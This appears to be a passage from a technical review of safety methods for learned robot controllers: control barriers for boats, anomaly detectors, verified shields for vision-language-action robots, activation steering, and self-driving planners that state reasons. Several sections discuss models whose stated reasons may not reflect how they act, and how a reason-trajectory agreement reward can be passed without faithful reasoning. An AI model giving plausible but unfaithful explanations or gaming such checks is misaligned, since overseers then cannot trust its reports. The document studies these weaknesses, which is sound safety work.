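| Policy | Success alone | Success with barrier | Collisions alone | Collisions with barrier |
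|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 84.2% | 87.0% | 11.22% | 0% |
| PPO with penalty | 89.7% | 96.7% | 0.007% | 0% |
| Constrained PPO | 84.0% | 94.0% | 0.001% | 0% |

For plain PPO, the barrier greatly reduced collisions but raised the success rate by only 2.8 percentage points. That rise could easily be chance, because success rates varied by about 10 points without the barrier and 13 with it. If every trip ended in success, a collision or a failure to arrive, the barrier also raised the share that failed to arrive from about 5 to 13 per cent, so most of the boats that would have crashed avoided a collision but did not reach their destination.

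With the other two policies, fewer boats got stuck when the barrier was on. These policies had learned to avoid collisions partly by barely moving, sometimes even in open water. The team says the barrier helps boats recover from this, but stresses that it adds no navigation skill, so a boat still depends on its policy to reach the target.

The two smallest collision rates are probably misprints. The team evaluated its policies over 100 trips, and even if it ran 100 for each of its 15 random seeds, a single collision would give a rate of 0.067 per cent, which is higher than either figure. The figures may be fractions printed with a percentage sign, so they would mean 0.7 and 0.1 per cent. Where the reported rate is zero, 100 trips without a collision only show that the true rate is probably below 3 per cent.

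The physical test with reported measurements ran the controller on a TurtleBot in a room. With the constrained policy alone, the robot reached its target in 72.7 per cent of trips and collided in 24.9 per cent. With the barrier, it reached the target every time without colliding. These are averages from ten trips. A robot that collides 24.9 per cent of the time would still have about a 6 per cent chance of making ten trips without a collision, so the result is promising but not conclusive. The overview includes a picture of a boat deployed on real water, but no success or collision rates for it.

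### What the barrier depends on

The barrier can only act on the distance it receives. Suppose the boat's sensor overestimates the distance to a wall by half a metre. At a true distance of 5 metres, the controller allows a speed of 0.97 metres per second instead of 0.8, and it stops the boat 2.5 metres from the wall instead of 3. If engineers know the largest possible error, they can add it to the clearance. An obstacle that the sensor misses, such as a rope just below the surface, doesn't appear in h.

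Errors in the motion model matter just as much. At 3.1 metres from the wall, the barrier in the example lets the boat approach at 0.05 metres per second. If an unmodelled current also pushes the boat towards the wall at 0.3 metres per second, the boat crosses the 3-metre line in about a third of a second. The simulated boats had no collisions despite drift, so the controller tolerates some error, but real currents may be stronger or last longer.

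The barrier also assumes that the boat reaches the commanded speed at once. In the example, a boat following the speed limit 5 metres from the wall has to slow down by 0.27 metres per second every second. If its motors can slow it by only 0.2, it will exceed the limit. The predictive controller accounts for the motors' limits, but it has no barrier condition of its own and only follows the corrected command as closely as possible.

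There are also problems in the published equations:

- For the boat, h depends only on position, while the turning rate changes only the boat's orientation. Turning therefore has no effect on the barrier condition, and the smallest correction never includes it. As written, the barrier can slow or reverse a boat but can't steer it. The version for the TurtleBot does include a turning term.

- The clearance d is the larger of a fixed threshold and the *squared* distance from the boat to the centre of an unsafe area. Taken literally, a boat 10 metres from that centre would have to stay 100 metres from every obstacle, and it would need even more room as it moved away. The calculation of dh/dt also treats d as constant, although this formula makes it change as the boat moves.

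- Removing the unsafe boxes from the safe set leaves ε-ProVe's undecided boxes inside it. The team calls its approach conservative, but that is true only if it counts the undecided boxes as unsafe, and the paper doesn't mention doing so.

The team's code may handle all this sensibly. But the proof that h stays positive doesn't cover the formulas as printed, so the evidence that the controller is safe comes from the test runs.

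### Detecting faults in service

Weed around a propeller can suddenly make the motion model wrong, and the barrier cannot detect this. *HMMs for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Robots* (Azzalini, Castellini and colleagues, 2020) presents a detector for such changes. It learns normal operation from recordings of normal runs, so it needs no examples of faults.

The detector uses a hidden Markov model, which treats a robot's behaviour as switching between a few hidden states. For a boat, these might correspond to driving straight, turning and holding position, though the model finds the states itself. Each state has a normal distribution of sensor readings. The detector can therefore take the current state into account when it checks a reading, since a speed that is typical on a straight line may be abnormal in a tight turn.

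While the boat runs, the detector repeats these steps:

1. Take the most recent readings, up to a fixed number, and work out the most likely sequence of hidden states behind them.
2. Find the state that occurs most often, and fit a bell-shaped distribution to the readings that belong to it.
3. Measure the distance between this distribution and the one the model learned for that state. If it exceeds a threshold, give a warning.

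The measure is the Hellinger distance between two distributions p and q, which the detector uses in squared form:

H² = ½ ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For a single signal with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the formula becomes

H² = 1 − √( 2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²) ) · exp( −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)) ).

Suppose a boat normally drives straight at 1 metre per second with a standard deviation of 0.1. If its recent average is 0.95 with the same standard deviation, H² is 0.03. If the average falls to 0.8, H² rises to 0.39. If the average stays at 1 but the standard deviation grows to 0.3, H² is 0.23. The detector can therefore also detect a boat that surges and slows while its average speed remains normal.

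Many older detectors instead calculate how likely the recent readings are under the model. This likelihood has no fixed range, which makes it hard to choose a threshold, and Azzalini and colleagues found it noisier. They tested their detector on data from real water-monitoring boats and from a robot that helps older people at home. It found faults in both the boats' paths and their speeds, and improved the area under the ROC curve by 6 per cent over standard methods. That area is the chance that a random abnormal moment gets a higher score than a random normal one. They also built an offline version that compares the models learned from two whole runs, which helps find slow changes from one day to the next.

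Recordings of real robots are noisy and contain few faults or none, so Castellini, Masillo and colleagues developed an augmented version of the detector. They alter normal readings in a way chosen to affect the Hellinger distance, then retrain the detector on both the original and altered data. Presumably this helps it learn which variations are harmless.

Bianchi and colleagues report results on several public datasets and on data from the boats of INTCATCH, a European Union research project. On the INTCATCH data, they compared scores averaged over 30 datasets for each amount of training data. The augmented detector did better than both the original and versions trained with random noise, artificial drift or other standard kinds of added data. Changes based on the Hellinger distance also worked better than changes based on likelihood. Unlike the barrier results, the INTCATCH results come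 from data that real boats recorded on the water, although the team ran the comparison afterwards.

### From a warning to a cause

A warning is more useful if it shows which signal changed. If the signals vary independently, 1 − H² for all of them together is the product of their individual 1 − H² values. For example, if a boat's speed has an H² of 0.39 and its battery voltage has an H² of 0.03, the combined H² is 1 − 0.61 × 0.97, or about 0.41, and nearly all of it comes from the speed.

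Castellini, Morasso and Farinelli (2022), researchers at Verona, ran the detector on a wheeled robot called Kairos as it moved between two positions in a laboratory with a production line. In *HMM-based anomaly interpretation for intelligent robots in Industry 4.0* (2023), they used this kind of breakdown, splitting the Hellinger distance into components and displaying them alongside the robot's movements on a map. They traced one odd movement to a wrong lidar reading caused by a window. A barrier that relied on that lidar would have received the same wrong distance.

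The signal that changed most may still be a long way from the fault. A boat with weed around its propeller slows down, but its speed sensor is fine. Meli (2024), in *Explainable Online Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems via Causal Discovery*, looks instead for changes in how signals affect each other. The method first learns a causal graph from normal data, with an arrow from one signal to another if the first helps to predict the second a moment later, even when the other relevant signals are known. The test for this is the conditional mutual information,

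I(X; Y | Z) = ∫ p(x, y, z) · log( p(x, y | z) / ( p(x | z) · p(y | z) ) ) dx dy dz,

which is zero if X and Y are independent once Z is known. For example, a boat's throttle setting predicts its speed, but only because it changes the motor current. Once the current is known, the throttle adds nothing, so the graph has arrows from throttle to current and from current to speed, but none from throttle to speed.

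Testing every combination of signals and delays would take too long, so Meli uses an existing algorithm called PCMCI. It starts with all the earlier readings as possible causes of a signal, then removes those that add no information about it once the strongest others are known. A second test also accounts for the causes of each remaining candidate, which removes links that only reflect a signal's own history. Meli assumes the links are linear, so a single coefficient gives the strength of each.

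While the boat is operating, the program estimates these coefficients again from live data and flags any link that has changed by more than a set threshold, say 0.3. Suppose the link from motor current to speed normally has a coefficient of 0.8. If weed wraps around the propeller, the motor draws more current but the boat hardly speeds up, and the coefficient falls to 0.2. The change of 0.6 exceeds the threshold, so the program reports the pair "current, speed", and an engineer could start by checking the propeller.

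Bianchi and colleagues report that the method had an F1 score of 95 per cent on a benchmark dataset from the Pepper service robot, compared with 90 per cent for neural networks. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, with recall, the share of real anomalies that the detector catches. The method's precision was 100 per cent, meaning it gave no false alarms, so its F1 score implies that it missed about one anomaly in ten. Meli also tested it on data from a water treatment plant, and says that it correctly identified the sources of more than ten different anomalies across the two datasets.

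### When the flagged signal is not the cause

The method assumes that the data include every common cause of the signals. Suppose a boat has no wind sensor, and wind makes it both drift off course and use more power. The program may then draw an arrow from heading error to power use. When the wind drops, this link disappears, and the program reports a fault in two working parts.

It also assumes that the links stay the same over time. If the team records normal runs on a calm lake and then moves the boat to a river, the current will change the relation between thrust and speed, even though nothing has broken. Before it learns the graph, the program removes signals that hardly vary in normal runs, so it could leave out a leak sensor that reads zero until the hull cracks.

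The program may detect a real fault but report the wrong part. A failing battery could weaken the motors, making the boat slower and harder to steer, and several links might change at once. The published algorithm checks the signals one at a time and stops at the first one with a changed link, so the part it reports can depend on the order in which it checks them. A better report would list every changed link and show which changed first.

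The robot could also test a suspected cause itself. *From Continual Learning to Causal Discovery in Robotics* (2023) proposes that robots act on their surroundings to collect data for their causal models, instead of relying only on what their sensors record. A boat with a suspected propeller fault could briefly run each motor harder in turn. If one motor draws more current but has little effect on the boat's motion, the fault is probably on that side. Wind would affect both tests. Near a shore or another boat, the barrier would have to check these commands like any others.

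## Robots controlled by large pretrained models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large pretrained network that receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs robot movements. Gammelli and colleagues describe VLAs as part of a shift from separate programs for perception, planning and control to single networks that do all three. This leaves no small component to verify separately. OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, has 7 billion parameters. The indoor-robot networks in the 2026 verification contest had at most 7.4 million, and the tools checked those only for tiny camera movements.

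One response is to leave the large model unverified but let a small network make the final decision. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) does this with a system called FEARL. Other researchers look inside the large model for the signals that control its behaviour and try to change them.

### A small network that picks the action

FEARL has two parts, a controller and a safety module. The controller is the large model, which takes the camera image and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers called the context vector, z. The safety module is a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. It takes z and the readings s from a safety sensor, such as lidar, and picks the action.

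The split works because the two decisions depend on different information. A robot needs vision and language to work out which of three coloured areas "go to the red one" refers to, but it can work out from a few distances that driving forward would hit a wall.

In the main simulated task, a Stretch 2 (a wheeled robot with an arm) drives to one of three areas named in the instruction. It can turn left, turn right or go forward. Its safety readings are 11 lidar distances across the half circle in front, each between 0 and 3 metres. Number the beams 1 to 11 from left to right. There are five rules:

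- If beams 1 to 3 all read 20 centimetres or less, the robot must not turn left or go forward. The same applies to beams 4 and 5.
- If beams 5 to 7 all read 20 centimetres or less, it must not go forward.
- If beams 7 and 8 both read 20 centimetres or less, it must not turn right or go forward. The same applies to beams 9 to 11.

### Why a rule must hold for every vector

No verifier can establish which vectors the controller will send, so the safety module has to obey the rules whatever it receives. For a range R of sensor readings and a set of forbidden actions, the property is:

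for every s in R and every z in [−1, 1]ᵏ, the safety module does not choose a forbidden action.

Here k is the number of values in z. Suppose a toy module reads one distance s in metres and one context number z, and goes forward whenever 3s + z is above 1.5. With z at 0, it stops 0.5 metres from an obstacle. At 0.2 metres the sum is 0.6 + z, so the module goes forward if z is above 0.9. The property fails, even if the controller has never sent such a value. Multiplying z by 0.8 inside the module would fix this, because the sum at 0.2 metres would be at most 1.4.

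The example also shows why z needs limits. If the controller could send z = 10, it could force the toy module forward at any distance. FEARL prevents this by passing each number through the tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1.

An exact proof of this kind would still hold if the controller misread the image, detected an object that wasn't there or received a malicious instruction. It would even hold if engineers replaced the controller, as long as they didn't change the safety module's weights. The drawback is that a module can fail verification because of vectors that no controller would send.

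FEARL's own guarantee is weaker because it comes from ε-ProVe, the sampling tool from the robot-boat case, which again allows up to 0.5 per cent of the certified inputs to be unsafe. The tool samples context vectors at random, while the real ones follow a pattern. In one version of the indoor task, three of the twelve context numbers only encode which area the instruction names, so in effect the controller uses only three combinations of them. A fault close to one of those combinations could be too small for the sampling to detect and still affect every trip to that area.

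### A shield that is only sometimes on

FEARL adds a shield for the inputs that ε-ProVe could not certify. If the current input lies in the certified region, the robot carries out the safety module's action. Otherwise, the shield checks the action against the rules and replaces it if it breaks one.

The idea comes from Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained more than 250 policies for each of two navigation tasks. On the simpler task, the five best policies had no collisions in 100 simulated trials, yet a verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. A shield that checked every action removed the collisions seen in a second set of measurements but multiplied the computing time by 31 to 40. It changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions, so most of the added time was spent checking actions that it left unchanged.

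Their remedy was to find out in advance where the shield was needed:

1. ε-ProVe divides the inputs into boxes and labels them safe or unsafe.
2. Marabou, the exact verifier used on the TurtleBot, checks every "safe" box. If it finds a counterexample, the box joins the unsafe ones.
3. A program groups the unsafe boxes and describes them with a compact formula.
4. While the robot runs, the shield switches on only for inputs that match the formula.

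Corsi, Kim and Fox do not report an exact check like the one in step 2. Such a check may be feasible, since Marabou has handled robot networks with two layers of 32 neurons, but it could take a long time for a safety module with up to 131 inputs and many boxes.

FEARL's shield may never need to switch off. Checking five conditions on 11 distances takes almost no time, probably less than checking whether a list of 23 numbers falls in a certified box. A permanent shield would also catch violations that the sampling missed. The certificate is more useful before deployment, when engineers want to know how much the policy will depend on the shield. The certificate would also save time in tasks where the shield is slow.

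### Results in simulation

Corsi, Kim and Fox tested FEARL on a playground task, an indoor task and an outdoor task, with two different controllers for the indoor one. In the playground task, a disc moves around a square and must not leave it. In the outdoor task, a four-legged Unitree GO2 robot must stay inside a 16-metre square.

| Task | Safety readings | Certified share | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield | Actions replaced |
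|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Position | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 11 lidar distances | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 11 lidar distances | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | Position and heading | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0.74% |

With the shield on, there were no violations in any task, though 100 episodes without a violation are still consistent with a true violation rate of up to 3 per cent.

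SmolVLA is a small ready-made VLA, so its results are the most relevant to the kind of model that people want to use. The shield reduced the violation rate from 2.7 per cent to zero, but it also lowered the success rate by 11.9 percentage points. One possible reason for the lower success rate is that the shield keeps turning the robot away from an obstacle and the policy keeps turning it back, until time runs out.

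This row also counts against using the certified share as a training target, as Corsi, Kim and Fox suggest. SmolVLA had a larger certified share than the custom controller, but the shield replaced about nine times as many of its actions. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that the number of replacements also depends on where the robot spends its time.

### What the certified share measures

Corsi, Kim and Fox describe the certified share as a proportion of the input domain. If that domain includes inputs to which no rule applies, they can raise the share, because every policy is safe on them.

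In the outdoor task, the rules cover exactly a quarter of all combinations of position and heading. If the safety percentage is calculated over all combinations, a policy that always drove forward would be safe on at least 75 per cent of them. FEARL's 82.7 per cent would then mean that the tool certified only about 31 per cent of the combinations where a rule applies.

The indoor result suggests otherwise. Readings of 20 centimetres or less make up one fifteenth of a beam's range, and each rule applies only when at least two beams read that low, so the five rules together cover about 1 per cent of the lidar readings. Any policy would therefore be safe on about 99 per cent of the domain, but the custom controller's figure is 78.9 per cent. Either the team counted only inputs where a rule applies, or ε-ProVe left a fifth of the domain undecided. In the first case, the outdoor result is much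 better than 31 per cent.

### Bounds that say nothing

FEARL comes with a formula for how often the shielded robot can break a rule:

violation rate ≤ ρ · d · μ.

Here ρ is the largest share of the certified region that may be unsafe, μ is the certified share of the domain, and d is the peak density of the inputs the robot visits. The value of d would be 1 if the robot visited all inputs equally often, and at least 1,000 if it spent all its time in a thousandth of the domain.

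With ρ = 0.005, d = 1,000 and μ = 0.789, the bound is 3.9. A rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless once d passes about 253, and d is far larger for real robots. The indoor module with the custom controller has 23 inputs. If each one stays within half of its range, d is at least 2²³, or about 8 million. Even when d has its ideal value of 1, the bound is 0.4 per cent per step, which would permit about two violations in an episode of 500 steps.

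The team uses a similar bound on lost performance to explain why the shield reduces performance so little. For the indoor robot, the bound allows a loss of at least 500 × 0.211 × 1, or about 105 points, while an episode's return always lies between about −5 and 1. The bound is therefore too loose to explain why the shield reduced performance only slightly in three of the four tests.

### The Stretch in a real room

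Corsi, Kim and Fox then ran a policy on a physical Stretch robot in a space of 2.5 by 1.8 metres. This version had no overhead image. It received the instruction, lidar readings, and the robot's position, which came from a separate tracking system. They did not retrain the policy for the real room.

| | Shield off | Shield on |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| Collided | 27.8% | 0% |

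Each condition had 18 episodes, so these percentages correspond to 11 successes both with and without the shield, and to five collisions without it. If no episode counted as both a success and a collision, two unshielded trips and seven shielded ones ended in neither. Like the boats' barrier, the shield replaced collisions with trips that did not arrive.

The shield probably helped. If it made no difference, the chance that all five collisions would fall in the unshielded half of the 36 episodes is about 2 per cent. The shielded robot's safety is much less certain, since it could have a true collision rate as high as about 15 per cent and still complete 18 trips without a collision.

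The certificate for this robot is weaker than stated. To save time, the team cut the sampling from 3,500 inputs per box to 100, and claimed with 97.6 per cent confidence that the unsafe share is at most 0.5 per cent. Under the tolerance-limit formula that Marzari and colleagues use, the confidence for a single box is only 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39 per cent. Reaching 97.6 per cent would take 745 inputs. With 100 inputs, the team could claim that confidence only for an unsafe share of at most about 3.7 per cent. For the original claim to hold for 1,000 boxes at once, each box would need about 2,120 inputs.

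The shield also replaced a larger share of actions than in simulation, 7.8 per cent compared with 0.12 and 1.13 per cent for the simulated indoor robots. The smaller room and the different inputs may explain part of this increase, but a sudden rise in replacements is a useful warning that a policy has not transferred well, and the robot can count replacements without extra sensors.

One failure shows the benefit of separate safety inputs. When the tracking system reported a wrong position, the robot lost its way but kept avoiding obstacles, because the shield used only the lidar. The simulated outdoor robot would not have this protection, because its safety readings are its position and heading. The same fault could take it out of its area while every rule appeared to hold.

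### Hazards the rules or the lidar miss

The lidar can detect some dangers that the rules don't cover. Neighbouring beams are 18 degrees apart, which is about 6 centimetres at a distance of 20 centimetres. A chair leg 4 centimetres wide therefore blocks at most one beam, but every rule needs at least two, so a policy could follow all the rules and still drive into the leg.

A flat wall causes the opposite problem. If the robot faces one squarely from 16 centimetres, beams 4 to 8 all read less than 20. The rules then forbid going forward, turning left and turning right, which are the robot's only actions, so the shield has no permitted action to choose. The robots in the tests may never have got this close, or the code may handle the case in a way that the published rules leave out.

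The way the program processes the readings creates other dangers. To reduce noise, it averages each beam over three to five scans, at about ten scans a second. If someone puts a foot in the path of a beam and its reading drops from 3 metres to 15 centimetres, a five-scan average is still 72 centimetres after four scans, so the rule applies only after half a second. At the simulated robot's speed of 0.25 metres per second, it would cover 12 centimetres in that time. When a beam returns no reading, the program enters 3 metres, which means open space. Glass, a very dark surface or a broken sensor could cause such a gap. Entering zero would be safer, though the robot might then stop too often.

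Other hazards depend on what an object is. Corsi, Kim and Fox give the example that a robot should not place a glass near the edge of a table. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) mentions handing a knife to a child and putting petrol on a stove. Distances alone cannot distinguish a knife from a spoon, so a rule about knives depends on the large model's understanding of the scene, the part FEARL leaves unverified.

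### Telling the model what not to do

The simplest way to give a VLA such a rule is to put it in the instruction. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, tested this on OpenVLA in LIBERO, a simulator for robot-arm tasks. The model completed the task in 78 per cent of runs when instructed to do it, and in 79 per cent when instructed *not* to do it.

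Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found the same with π0.5, a VLA with 3 billion parameters. When told not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 simulated runs. Yet information about the instruction does reach the network, because a simple classifier could tell different types of instruction apart with over 99 per cent accuracy from the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute. Someone relying on that classifier alone might explain that the robot had taken the "do not" into account. That explanation would be plausible but unfaithful, because the robot's behaviour did not change.

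Researchers therefore test explanations by changing the activations. In activation patching, they record the activations from one run, copy some of them into another, and see whether the action changes. Srivastava and Aqlan used this to find where OpenVLA represents its goal. The first action depends mostly on the activations at the instruction's words up to layer 12, and on those at the last token of the prompt from layer 16. Adding a fixed vector to the activations at the instruction's words in layer 8 redirected the robot to another task in 12 of 18 runs.

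Grant and colleagues tested activation patching on a physical robot arm, a UR10e. They recorded π0.5's activations while it stacked blocks, then copied them into runs where the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. The arm went for the blocks in all 26 runs. When they copied activations from the toy task into block-stacking runs, it went for the toy in 18 of 26. The team then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm reached for the old position and closed its gripper there, even if nothing was there.

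This suggests that the copied activations encode a path to a fixed place rather than an idea such as "pick up the block", which may help explain why VLAs often fail when someone moves an object slightly. However, without the copied activations, the arm went to the object's new position, so the model can use the camera image. The physical tests also covered only one model and one pair of tasks.

### Steering a physical robot

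Steering means changing activations on purpose to get better behaviour, without retraining. The first attempt on a VLA was by Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. Part of each layer computes a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

output = Σ fᵢ(x) · wᵢ,

where the input x determines the weights fᵢ. Each vector wᵢ makes some words more likely, so a person can label it by reading those words. The team picked vectors associated with "slow", for example, and set their weights to a constant.

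On a UR5 arm, "low" vectors made the robot carry a toy penguin lower, but "high" vectors had little effect. The speed test was only partly physical, because the arm always carried out the unsteered actions while the team measured how far the steered model would have moved it. By that measure, "slow" vectors worked but "fast" ones did not. Häon and colleagues warn that a group of vectors can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", two behaviours a safety engineer would want to separate.

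Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, added a measurement. They fit a linear formula, the observer, that estimates some feature of the behaviour from the activations x:

estimate = W · x + b.

If the estimate is above a chosen limit, they make the smallest change to x that brings it back:

change = (limit − estimate) · W / ‖W‖².

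Suppose W is (3, 4), b is 0 and x is (2, 1), so the estimate is 10. If the limit is 5, x changes by −5 · (3, 4)/25, or (−0.6, −0.8). The new x is (1.4, 0.2), and its estimate is 5. This resembles the smallest correction that the boats' barrier makes to a command, but here the guarantee covers only the estimate, and the robot's behaviour may not match it.

The team ran π0.5 on a physical arm 50 times per method for each task. The table shows how often the robot did what they wanted.

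| Method | Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle | Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 14% | 52% | 48% |
| Changed instruction | 46% | 40% | 62% |
| Häon and colleagues' method | 38% | 64% | 94% |
| Observer and correction | 74% | 100% | 100% |

These rules can't be defined in terms of lidar readings, and the last two columns are the best evidence from a physical robot that steering can enforce such a rule. The robot chose the fork more often when the instruction was changed, but with 50 runs the difference could be due to chance.

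Fifty correct choices out of 50 are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 6 per cent, which is high when a failure means putting metal in a blender. The team fitted the observers to unsteered runs of the same tasks, labelled with what the robot did, so the result may not hold in a new kitchen. The test also ended once the robot had handled the chosen object, and the blender never ran. Buurmeijer and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee safety, and suggest combining it with filters on the robot's actions.

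Steering was unnecessary in one simulated task, where the robot had to keep an object below or above a certain height while carrying it. Steering worked, but so did clipping the commanded movement. A height limit, like a distance limit, is easier to enforce on the action than inside the network.

Steering can also help after something has gone wrong. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), researchers found steering directions in simulation and used them on a real navigation robot, in over 40 trials across eight scenes. The robot first drove without steering. If an operator saw it commit to a wrong turn or get stuck in a loop, the team switched the steering on. This improved the success rate, but some of the failed trips might have succeeded on a second attempt without steering. A person also had to notice each failure first, which would be too late to prevent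 a harmful action such as handing over the knife.

### Rules that need scene understanding

*Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* proposes finding the few concepts behind unsafe behaviour and suppressing them while the robot runs. This may be no more reliable than correcting a dangerous concept, because a network can store the same concept in several places. Grant and colleagues switched off single features linked to a concept and saw no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the model.

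A summary of the activations can also seem accurate but omit information the robot needs. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's activations with a reconstruction that captured over 95 per cent of their variation but was averaged over the steps of the planned movement, and the success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent. Anyone who suppresses a concept should therefore run the robot afterwards to check whether the danger has gone and whether the robot still works.

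FEARL could be combined with an observer that estimates from the large model's activations whether the robot is holding a knife. The safety module would receive that estimate along with the lidar distances, and a verifier could then prove that the module never extends the arm towards a person when the estimate is above 0.5. None of these studies tests such a design. The proof would cover the module but not the observer, so if the observer missed one knife in 50, the robot could extend that knife towards a child without breaking the verified rule. Engineers would have to measure how often the observer misses a knife in real images of many knives and kitchens, and add a margin for those they had not tested.

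## Self-driving cars that state their reasons

Some experimental self-driving cars give a reason for each manoeuvre as they drive, either as a label on a screen or as a sentence. Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional do this by making the car's planner work through named concepts such as "close to cyclist". NVIDIA instead trains a vision-language-action model to write a short explanation and then a trajectory, the path and speed the car should follow for the next few seconds. Either kind of reason can sound convincing without reflecting how the system chose the manoeuvre.

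### A planner that has to use named concepts

The MIT and Motional system, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. Motional's planner is a neural network that first condenses camera and lidar data into an internal summary of the scene, then turns the summary into a trajectory. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers insert CW-Net in the middle:

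1. The first part of the planner computes its internal summary as before.
2. CW-Net translates the summary into concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle".
3. The last part of the planner has to use these concepts to choose the trajectory.
4. The car outputs the concepts as an explanation, together with the trajectory.

The team trained CW-Net on 130 million example scenes, each labelled with several concepts. They also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions, so that adding the explanations would not change the driving. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, written for Motional, Tomov (2026) reports that CW-Net's driving performance was within 1 per cent of leading planners on a benchmark. As with the decision trees, a similar average doesn't rule out worse driving in rare, dangerous scenes.

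There is good reason to think CW-Net's explanations are faithful because, as Tomov describes it, the last part of the planner acts only on the concepts. However, the concept scores may carry information that the labels don't show. Suppose "close to cyclist" is a score between 0 and 1, and it tends to be 0.71 on left bends and 0.74 on right bends. The last part of the planner could learn to act on that difference, while the screen shows only "close to cyclist". Researchers call this leakage, and it can affect any network that passes graded concept scores forward.

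An explanation that is faithful to the planner can also be wrong about the road. In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the operator blamed the cone. The team took the cone away, but the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. The explanation was useful because it correctly identified what the planner was responding to.

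A test with a cyclist exposed a more dangerous fault. The car stopped every time it approached the cyclist, so the safety driver assumed that the planner was reacting to the cyclist. The concepts showed that it was not. The planner had chosen a trajectory that would have caused a collision, and a separate emergency braking system had stopped the car. After seeing this, the driver was more careful around the cyclist. Tomov says the team used an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps, so we can infer little from this fault about the cars Motional runs today.

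The two accounts differ on where the car drove. MIT News mentions only a private track, while Tomov adds public roads around Las Vegas. The team also ran larger online studies using situations recorded on Las Vegas roads, and found that the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do. Testing predictions is more demanding than asking whether people like an explanation, because a prediction can be wrong.

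### A model that writes a reason before it plans

NVIDIA describes the first of its reasoning models for cars in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The model receives images from two front cameras and a record of the car's own recent motion. It writes a reason, for example that the car is stopping for a stop sign and has to let two other vehicles go first, and then plans about six seconds of driving. Each part can draw on everything before it, in the order

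images, own motion, reason, trajectory.

The trajectory can therefore depend on the reason, but it can also depend directly on the images and the car's motion. CW-Net is meant to prevent that direct dependence.

To teach the model to give reasons, NVIDIA needed examples. It found that existing datasets often contained vague advice ("be cautious"), irrelevant facts such as sunny weather, or causes that appeared only later in the video. Its own dataset, Chain of Causation, has 700,000 video segments. Human annotators label a segment as follows:

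1. A rule picks a key moment, typically half a second before the car starts to change its behaviour.
2. The annotator watches only the two seconds before that moment and lists whatever could have influenced the decision, such as a pedestrian or a red light.
3. The annotator then watches the next six seconds and picks the car's first decision from a fixed list of seven for speed and eight for steering, with at most one of each.
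4. The annotator writes a reason that links the decision to causes from step 2.

People checked roughly a tenth of the data. Models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest by a similar procedure, with access to the car's actual trajectory. To evaluate the labels, NVIDIA had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about the causes in 2,000 samples, and its answers agreed with human judgements 92 per cent of the time.

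The procedure keeps hindsight out of the list of causes, but the reasons are still an observer's inference about why someone else drove as they did. A model that imitates them perfectly has learned to write what a careful observer would write, which may not describe how the model chose its own trajectory.

### How training rewards agreement

NVIDIA trains the model in three stages. The first starts from Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model, and teaches it to predict the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path at 64 future points. A second network, the action expert, learns to turn random noise into the final trajectory in ten steps, using the main model's internal representation of the images, motion and reason. In the second stage, the model learns to imitate the labelled reasons and trajectories.

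NVIDIA acknowledges that imitation alone can produce reasons that contradict the planned driving or mention things that are not in the scene. The third stage therefore uses reinforcement learning, with three rewards:

- A large reasoning model compares the written reason with the labelled one and gives it 0 to 5 points, based on the behaviour described and the causes named.
- A rule-based program checks whether the reason and the trajectory agree, and gives 1 or 0.
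- A trajectory score favours paths close to the human driver's and penalises collisions and jerky movements.

To check agreement, the program translates the trajectory into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", then extracts the intended behaviour from the text. The reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the program can't find a driving decision in the text.

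The model produces several outputs for each scene, and training favours those whose reward is above the group's average, r̄. An output with reward rᵢ has an advantage Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄ and a training weight proportional to exp(βAᵢ). Suppose β is 1 and four outputs differ only in the agreement check, which two of them pass. The advantages are 0.5 for a pass and −0.5 for a fail, so each output that passed gets about 37 per cent of the weight and each that failed gets about 13 per cent.

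The agreement check compares the car's action with the action the text describes, and ignores the stated cause. "Slowing for the pedestrian" and "slowing for the red light" both score 1 if the car slows. The reasoning model checks the stated cause against the label and the image, but not against whatever produced the trajectory. A model could therefore use the same images to produce the text and the trajectory independently, and still get full marks on all three rewards.

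### Results in simulation and on the road

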